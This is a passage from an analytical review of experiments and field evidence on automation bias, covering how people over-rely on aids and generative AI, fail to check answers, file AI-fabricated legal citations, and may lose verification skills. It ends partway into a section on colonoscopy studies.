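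The conclusion is reasonable but a little too simple. People reading a scenario have time to compare two stated reliabilities, but a person steering with a joystick does not. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people made commission errors after looking at all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The pilots' false memories are more consistent with this effect than with a simple failure to look. Recording which gauges or reference pages people consult would show how many errors they make without looking at the information and how many they make after looking at it.

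In Skitka's other scenarios, when one source called for shutting down a nuclear reactor and the other for leaving it alone, students leaned towards whichever source recommended action, whether it was the computer or the gauge. The false instructions in the flight simulator also told students to act, usually when the gauges called for no action. Some of the 65% who complied may therefore have preferred to act, rather than deferring to the computer in particular.

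Researchers can test for anchoring by varying when people see the advice. If anchoring matters, people who commit to an answer beforehand should follow wrong advice less. The mammography experiment compared right with wrong suggestions rather than early with late ones, so it can't distinguish anchoring from plain deference. But anchoring can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice, because some give up correct answers they had already reached. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

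People often make less effort when others share a task, and they may treat an aid as a teammate and feel less responsible. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more false instructions (a correlation of .66) and missed more unannounced events (.44). But they answered after the task, when those who had relied on the aid throughout would naturally say so. In a stronger test, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because they were more conscientious in general.

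Another experiment in Skitka's report compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. Adding a second person did not reduce commission or omission errors. Explicitly teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omission errors. The two errors therefore probably have partly different causes. A warning can remind people to check an instruction in front of them, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts them to check.

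### How an aid can mislead people and still help

Skitka's report shows that students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of all 100 events together.

| Average number of errors | With the aid | Without the aid |
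|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 events with false instructions | 3.9 | about 0 |
| All 100 events | 11.3 | 16.3 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six. Automation bias was severe, and the students were still better off with the aid. (The zero comes from subtracting the other figures from the total, and it is unsurprising, since people without an aid received no false instructions to obey.)

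The aid prevented about 0.13 errors per event when it was right and added about 0.52 per event when it failed. If students kept behaving the same way, these effects would cancel out at a failure rate of about 20%. The aid actually failed on 12% of events, so it reduced errors overall. But the students would have been better off without it if an error on an event where the aid failed did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an error on any other event. This could easily be true in a cockpit, if the events that an aid handles badly are also the unusual and dangerous ones.

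In the prescribing experiment, by contrast, alerts increased errors overall. Students made about 0.57 errors per case without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones, counting both harmful medicines they missed and safe ones they withheld. Half of the cases with alerts had wrong ones, so the average with alerts was 0.78. If students had behaved the same way, software that was wrong in fewer than about a third of cases would have reduced errors.

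Both break-even points assume that people's behavior stays the same as the aid's reliability changes, which is probably wrong. People might trust a more reliable aid more and catch fewer of its failures, while they would learn to check an aid that failed constantly. The calculations also assume that people's unaided skill stays fixed. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) describes a study in which endoscopists' results without AI got worse after they had worked with it, though critics dispute that working with AI caused the decline.

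People can also do better with an aid without being a good check on it. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, so it would have scored 88 with nobody supervising it. The students and the aid together scored 88.7. The students were right on nearly half of the 12 events where the aid failed, but they lost almost as many points by making mistakes on events where it was right.

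## How people take answers from generative AI

Advice from generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images on request, is broader and harder to check than a prescribing alert. An alert concerns one drug and one patient, it is right or wrong, and the doctor can look the drug up. Someone can ask a chatbot about a rash, a contract and a train journey within ten minutes, and each answer may run to several paragraphs in which most sentences are true and one is false. Often there is no single correct version to compare the answer with, as with a letter of complaint or a summary of a meeting.

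Users also choose when to ask a chatbot, whereas an alert appears whether or not the doctor needs it. People often ask because they don't know the answer, which is when they are least able to notice a mistake. And wrong answers are usually as well written as right ones. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the psychologist Steven Shaw contrasts AI with human experts, who know one field, aren't always available, and show when they are unsure.

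All this makes reliance on chatbots hard to study. Researchers can count errors only on questions with known answers, which leave out much of what people use chatbots for. Two sets of experiments from 2026 use such questions despite this limitation.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten.

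Participants with access to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden prompts made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
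| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Correct chatbot answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14 (the abstract gives 15). The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who had it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people working alone. The gain was larger than the loss partly because people would have got more than half of the puzzles wrong without the chatbot. With the same behavior, access to the chatbot would have lowered overall accuracy only if it had been wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles or more.

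People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for people without it, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. Confidence did not fall significantly among people whose chatbot was wrong more often. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had little reason to revise their confidence.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a limited task, such as using a calculator for arithmetic, but stays in charge of the reasoning. The distinction makes sense, but the experiments only infer it from participants' answers. When participants opened the chat and its answer was wrong, the researchers counted the case as surrender if they followed the answer, and as offloading if they rejected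 it and solved the puzzle correctly. Across the experiments, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

This scoring is questionable both for people who followed the wrong answer and for those who rejected it. Someone who followed it may have read the rationale carefully and found it persuasive, or may already have reached the same answer. Someone who discarded the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone has offloaded very little. The researchers measured how often people end up with the AI's wrong answer, which matters whatever their reasoning.

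### The 80% figure

*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The exact figure, 79.8%, comes from the first experiment and covers only puzzles where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer and the participant had opened the chat.

Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. When they opened it, they followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, which amounts to about 42% of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong.

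Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and people whose chatbot gave the wrong answer got 68.5% wrong. For every 100 puzzles, people followed wrong advice about 42 times but made only 14 more errors than people without a chatbot. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

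### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the timer cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same timer, people who used the chatbot at least twice did much better than this when it was right, solving 71.3% of the puzzles, and much worse when it was wrong, solving 12.1%.

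The timer had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice after opening the chat (74.6% without it, 72.3% with it), but it made successful corrections rarer. Pooling the experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure rejected the wrong advice and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases.

The third experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether people would scrutinize advice more if they had a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious in general.

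| Puzzles solved correctly | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot (one puzzle each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

But reward and feedback helped most when there was no chatbot. Without reward and feedback, people scored 12 points lower with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot. With them, the gap was 19 points. The figures without a chatbot rest on one puzzle per person, so the gap may not really have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank. Much of the improvement probably came from people trying harder at every puzzle.

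The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The feedback may have taught them that this chatbot was often wrong. People outside a laboratory rarely get such feedback within seconds.

Participants were less likely to follow wrong advice if they did well on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking, and more likely to follow it if they trusted AI. Across the experiments, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 4.4 times the odds of following wrong advice rather than correcting it. However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have increased their trust. Those who did well on the intelligence test may have resisted wrong advice because they could solve the puzzles themselves and compare their answers with the chatbot's, rather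 than because they were more vigilant.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Every answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments was right or wrong, but people can also decline to answer, which is often the best choice when they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants on whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer.

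Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in a cartoon or the vehicle a character drives. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

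| Share of questions on which people declined to answer | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Experiment 2 | 17% | 1% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3 | 32% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4 | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people had to request the advice. In Experiment 4 it appeared automatically beside every question, and the drop was about the same. This is relevant to web search, where an AI answer may appear above the results without anyone asking for it.

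With no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence, measured only in Experiment 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. The fall in correct answers shows that people gave up answers that would have been right, as well as filling in blanks. Some of those answers were sensible guesses rather than knowledge, because the marking was generous: "a car" counted as correct for the vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the turtle. But even the guesses were better than the AI's advice.

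When money was at stake, participants won ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice a little less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3). With AI, their accuracy rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The average shares of right and wrong answers in Experiment 3 work out to a loss of about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without, while someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

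Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when a fluent answer is available. A simpler explanation, consistent with the confidence ratings, is that participants may have kept the same threshold but mistakenly believed the chatbot. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, people should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. Participants with AI were about 74% sure on average, so they had no reason to decline.

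Fluency is also a plausible explanation, but neither set of experiments tested it. To test it, an experimenter could give people the same wrong answer as a single word, in hesitant prose, or in confident prose. If people followed all three equally often, they would be responding to the answer's source rather than to how well it read.

### Why these are not error rates in ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these could reasonably expect a chatbot to know the color of a football kit. Whether such trust is reasonable depends on how often the AI is right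 about what a person actually asks, and both sets of experiments set that rate artificially.

The number of errors people accept depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often they follow its wrong answers. If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong and its user follows 80% of the wrong ones, the user accepts 40 errors, or 4% of all answers. If 500 are wrong, the user accepts 400 at the same rate. The user might well follow more than 80% of wrong answers when they are rare, but would still accept at most 50 errors in the first case. These accepted errors should be compared with the mistakes the user would have made without the chatbot.

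The experiments also left out most ways of checking. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so they could check answers only by their own reasoning. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the films. In ordinary use people can look up an answer, and they have more reason to when more than ten cents is at stake.

Participants were also unfamiliar with the task. An accountant asking about tax may notice an odd figure, but few people have the expertise to recognize a wrong answer about a cartoon turtle in the same way. Both chatbots were also weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so it's unclear whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of them. Each participant took part in a single session, which can't show how checking changes over months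 of use.

### What people do outside the laboratory

It is much easier to find out whether people use AI than whether they check its answers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Chatbot logs can confirm such figures, but they don't show whether a user then looked up the answer in a reference book.

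Surveys rely on what people say about themselves. Two-thirds of the chatbot users in Pyae's survey said they double-checked answers before acting. That seems inconsistent with how readily people followed wrong advice in the experiments, but the survey and the experiments measure different things. People may check when something important depends on the answer and not bother with a puzzle. They may also count rereading the answer as checking it.

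*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports from field data that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems, and interprets this as cognitive surrender "operating at population scale". Surrender would reduce the time spent, but so would using AI for the tedious steps and checking the result, so time alone can't distinguish the two.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide better evidence of people not checking, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The problem was public knowledge by then, and lawyers have kept filing briefs with made-up cases.

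In one Arizona appeal over Social Security benefits, a judge found that 12 of 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News (2025) reports that three of the citations included case numbers and the initials of real judges, but the cases did not exist. Such details normally suggest that somebody has looked at the case, but a language model can produce them for a case that doesn't exist. They therefore give a false sign of accuracy to a reader who doesn't look up the citation, though looking it up makes the error easy to catch.

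Tools built for lawyers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research systems that retrieve real documents.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material fabricated by generative AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the US entries and attributed 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers.

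| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 361 |

More lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents now look for invented cases, so the growth doesn't show that lawyers check less than they used to. The counts also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If US lawyers had filed a million AI-assisted documents so far in 2026, 361 would be 0.04% of them, but it would be 0.7% of 50,000. The database leaves out every invented case that nobody noticed, and it probably undercounts subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has recorded 100 cases, some of them only suspected.

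The filings show that training, a professional duty and the threat of punishment don't guarantee even a quick and easy check. These lawyers knew how to look up a case and had far more at stake than ten cents. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses on using AI. The threat of punishment may be weaker than it looks. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a financial penalty or fee award in 158, with a median of $3,000. A lawyer who thinks an invented case is unlikely, and getting caught even less likely, may give the penalty little weight.

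Some people who file false citations never meant to rely on a chatbot. In November 2026 a senior prosecutor in England had to explain why she had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Her case resembles Experiment 4, in which people saw advice they hadn't requested.

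Adding another professional doesn't necessarily help either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

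## What makes people check more or less over time

A check isn't worth doing if the effort it takes outweighs the harm it prevents, even if it occasionally finds an error. The lawyers who filed briefs citing invented cases skipped an easy check that was probably worth doing, but many checks aren't. People who check less as a system improves may be responding sensibly to what they have seen, depending on how often the system is wrong, how much harm its errors do and how likely a check is to find them.

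### When a check pays

On average, a check pays when

error rate × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors. In the made-up cases below, most errors take an hour to fix, but one kind destroys 2,000 hours of work, about a working year.

| | Common, cheap errors | Uncommon, cheap errors | Very rare, very costly errors |
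|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Loss avoided by catching one | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2,000 hours |
| Average saving per check | 4.8 minutes | 14 seconds | 9.6 minutes |
| Cost per check | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Does the check pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

When errors do little harm, checking is no longer worth the effort once the error rate falls below about 4%. A person is therefore right to check everything when a system is wrong 10% of the time and to stop checking once it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

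The very serious error is different because checking for it is worthwhile even though the checks almost never find anything. A person who handles 20 outputs a day, or 5,000 a year, would catch such an error about once every two and a half years. In two years out of three, the checks would find nothing, but over the long run they would save almost five times as much work as they take.

A habit of not checking, learned from minor errors, fails when the same person also faces serious ones. In 10,000 outputs there would be 50 minor errors and one serious one. Nearly all the errors this person sees are minor, which makes checking seem not worth the trouble, but the serious one accounts for 98% of the expected loss. If the outputs that might do great harm are recognizable, the person could solve this by checking only those. Grigorev now follows a rule like this by reading every list of planned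 deletions.

The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms and anything the checker learns from checking. It also treats the checker's skill as fixed, though skill may fade without practice.

People seem to consider the stakes when deciding how much to check. When Pyae asked chatbot users what they always verify, 68% chose factual content and 37% chose creative ideas. One programmer in a 2026 experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes, so there was no need to put in as much effort.

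If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, making checks easier should reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Earlier experiments had often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In these studies they did when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's suggestion easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, much as rewards combined with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments. So at least some overreliance is a choice about effort, though people solving a maze can see everything they need to check an answer, which is usually not true of legal or medical questions.

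### Could looking less be the best policy?

The same reasoning applies to monitoring, since looking at one display means looking away from another. Moray and Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency for this reason. They also thought the word unfair, writing that so-called complacent behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

We can only tell whether people look too little if we know how much they should look. Bagheri and Jamieson worked this out for the 1993 flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They had repeated the experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. People with constant, highly reliable automation again caught the smallest share of failures, and they also looked at the automated gauges less than the other groups.

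Bagheri and Jamieson then estimated how performance on each of the three tasks depended on how often a person looked at it, and calculated the division of attention that would minimize total losses. The best policy was to look at the automated gauges about every 4.3 seconds, and it was almost the same whether the automation caught 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. Nobody could fully meet this benchmark, because the calculation left no time for looking at the keyboard.

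By that benchmark, people with the reliable automation looked too little at first, but they improved. By the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, they divided their attention about as well as the other groups. If long experience with reliable automation causes complacency, they should have got worse, as the participants in Bailey and Scerbo's studies did.

The benchmark depends on a debatable choice about how bad it is to miss a failure. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that missing all the failures was equally bad in both conditions. But the reliable automation left only two failures to catch in ten minutes, and the unreliable automation left seven, so each missed failure counted three and a half times as much when the automation was reliable. If each missed failure had counted the same in both conditions, the best policy would have been to look less often at the reliable automation, and the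 people who did so might not have been looking too little.

A more practical objection to treating reduced checking as optimal is that people seldom know the error rate or the stakes. They can learn enough from experience about errors that do little harm. With the figures above, about 90 checks in a row that find nothing are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the level at which checking is worth the time. For the error that wastes a working year, that level is one in 48,000. Showing that the true rate was lower would take about 180,000 clean checks, or 36 years at 20 a day, and the system would change many times in that period.

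A system's good record can justify no longer checking for errors that do little harm, but it is almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters. People have to judge that risk by considering what the system could do, such as whether it has permission to delete a database.

Even people who reason well may be unprepared, because thinking through unlikely events also takes attention. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), written after the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, presents an economic model of this. Its agents can process only a limited amount of information when planning. They end up unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the right response is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and if each agent gains more from an action when others take it too. The first two conditions fit a destructive command in a long series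 of harmless ones, because it is rare and the right response is to stop and read it instead of approving it as usual.

### What success and failure teach

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Several described something close to the cost-benefit rule, checking more when the task mattered and less when they were in a hurry. They also checked less after the AI had repeatedly done well. One had examined the AI's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

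Some users knew they were checking less, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only after something went wrong. When an AI cited an article that didn't exist, one user said the failure "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. These accounts are the memories of a dozen people, most of them students, so they suggest how a habit might change but not how often it does.

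Dissanayake and colleagues tested how long such a shock lasts in 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, visibly failed a test on another, and passed the supplied tests despite a hidden defect on the remaining one. Participants knew those tests covered only basic functions.

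Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 65 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of these checks could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They probably overestimated the chance that their checks would find an error, which would make a further check seem less worthwhile than it was.

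Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success can undo the effect.

This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The 11 cases came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to fix than others (participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another), although the difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Fading caution also can't fully explain a success rate as low as one in 11. Participants fixed about 39% of hidden defects that came before the visible failure, so people whose extra caution had worn off should have returned to roughly that rate, not fallen to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, must account for part of the drop.

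Learning that they had missed an error may have affected participants for longer. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in that round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant to the task. One participant said that failing a task after feeling sure of all three "made me think there might be a trap". Everyone saw their results, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

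### When an error teaches too much

A visible error can also make people too suspicious. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. This form of underreliance can lead to more errors. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 answers. If its user then goes back to working alone, and is right 80% of the time, errors will become four times as common.

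Reacting strongly to one error can be rational, though. If a system cites an article that doesn't exist, that is a reason to look up every source it gives, but a much weaker reason to stop using it to shorten letters. An appropriate reaction would therefore target the kind of output that failed. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback didn't cause general suspicion.

The same person could show both complacency and algorithm aversion. Someone who judges a system mainly by its latest results, rather than its long-run error rate, will check too little after a run of successes and trust it too little after a failure.

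### When nobody else seems to check

People also learn from colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores how this might work, using a computer simulation of 400 people who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a simulated person works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or uses the AI and checks its answer. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0.

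The simulated people choose by comparing what they expect from each option:

- Working alone is worth their own chance of success minus the effort.
- Accepting unchecked is worth the score they expect from the AI, minus a small cost of using it.
- Verifying is worth more than accepting if they expect to correct enough errors, but it costs extra, especially on hard tasks.

Users usually, but not always, pick the best option, and then update their beliefs about the AI. If they verify an answer, they learn how good it was, whereas accepting it unchecked teaches them less and makes the AI look better than it is. This is a reasonable assumption, since people never notice many of the errors they accept.

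Biswas then connected the simulated people in a network. When they learned only from each other's experiences with the AI, their beliefs became more alike, but on average they relied on it no more than before. When they copied each other's opinions instead, the best-connected people could pull everyone else towards trust or caution.

Biswas then added social proof, which makes accepting outputs unchecked more attractive to people who see their neighbors doing it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people verified 29% of the time without social proof and 0.2% of the time at its strongest setting. The average score lost to unchecked errors rose from 0.30 to 0.52 per task, although neither the AI nor the people's abilities had changed. Verification declined gradually as social proof grew stronger, so an organization might not notice the change.

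The model comes close to assuming that social proof reduces checking. Biswas added a bonus for doing what the neighbors do, and the simulated people responded to it. The simulation shows how large the effect could become once people start reacting to each other, but the size of the bonus doesn't come from data on real workers. The AI's quality and the network also stay fixed. The model assumes that people can see who checks, whereas in an office a colleague usually sees only the finished memo and may not know whether anyone looked up its sources.

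Biswas also compared remedies under moderate social proof, where people verified 4% of the time. Making verification visible raised that rate to 100%, weakening the social proof raised it to 17%, and making checks easier raised it only to 12%. The last result seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which easier checking helped.

But the remedies weren't equally strong. In the model, adding an amount *x* to the value of an option multiplies the odds of choosing it over another by e^(10*x*). Visible verification could add up to 1.0, which multiplies the odds of verifying by about 22,000, while making checks easier could add at most 0.15, which multiplies them by 4.5. It isn't surprising that visible verification worked better. Weakening social proof is a fairer comparison because it could change the odds by a factor of at most 3.3, and it still did slightly better than making checks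 easier. Biswas also found that, under these conditions, the effort of verification had more influence on overreliance than any other parameter tested. The simulation is therefore a good reason to test whether seeing others check makes people check more, but it gives little reason to stop trying to make checks easier.

### Six months of surveys

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at one German campus three times over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people left or joined between surveys. The researchers had no comparison group and ran no significance tests. Their results describe what these people reported and can't show that using AI changed them.

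The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The share who said they could check whether a solution to a difficult problem was correct went from 86% to 91% and then down to 68%. The fall from the first survey to the last amounts to about three people, and students made up 43% of the first group but 61% of the last. The fall is therefore weak evidence that depending on AI made people less confident in their ability to check.

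Each survey also included four math problems, from a simple percentage to a profit calculation with several constraints, and participants could use ChatGPT. Their accuracy was roughly flat across the three surveys, at 75%, 76% and 72%. The steep decline the paper emphasizes, from 95% to 48%, is the difference between the easiest and the hardest problem in the third survey, not a change over time. The paper also gives two figures for that hardest problem, 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another. The first matches the reported count of 11 correct answers out of 23.

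Participants were overconfident about that problem. In the first survey, 64% of those who answered the question thought their solution was correct, and 67% thought they could prove it. In the third survey, those figures were 94% and 80%, with about the same accuracy. Participants may have become more confident without getting better at the problem, but the change is uncertain because the groups were small and their members changed between surveys.

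Hümmer and colleagues asked people how they usually approached difficult or complex problems, which was the closest they came to measuring whether people checked answers. The share who thought first, then searched the internet and then asked ChatGPT rose from 14% to 39%. The share who went straight from thinking to ChatGPT rose from 5% to 26% and then fell to 9%. People who also search the internet can compare ChatGPT's answer with what they found, but the study did not observe whether anyone checked an answer.

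## How the skills needed for checking fade or fail to form

The campus surveys recorded whether people thought they could check a difficult solution, but did not measure whether that ability had changed. Someone who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may be trying less hard because they are used to having help. The first problem calls for practice, the second for teaching, and the third for a reason to make an effort.

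Medical writers distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning something false from an AI's mistakes.

### Three reasons for doing worse alone

Testing people without AI before and after months of using it, alongside a control group, would reveal any decline in performance but not its cause. To distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, researchers would have to pay participants well for accuracy on some of the final tests. The study would need both beginners and experts.

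| | Lost skill | Skill never formed | Less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test before AI | Good | Poor | Good |
| Unaided test after months with AI | Worse | Still poor, while beginners without AI improve | Worse |
| Same test with a strong reason to try | Still worse | Still poor | Recovers |

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose a long-term study of how practice affects checking. They conclude that none of the evidence they review shows whether a change in practice, by itself, alters people's later ability to detect errors unaided.

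Short experiments can at least show whether people give up more easily after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. About half had a chatbot, which the researchers had supplied with the solutions, for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

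Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. A second experiment with 667 people used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems and skipped 10%, compared with 77% and 7% for people who had not. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

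Giving up explains at most about half of the remaining gap, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Carelessness may explain some of the rest, since pay didn't depend on correct answers. But the people without a chatbot had also just practiced on 11 problems and seen the solutions to those they got wrong. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make people forget the fractions they learned at school, so the experiment probably measured a mixture of lower effort and missed practice.

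### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

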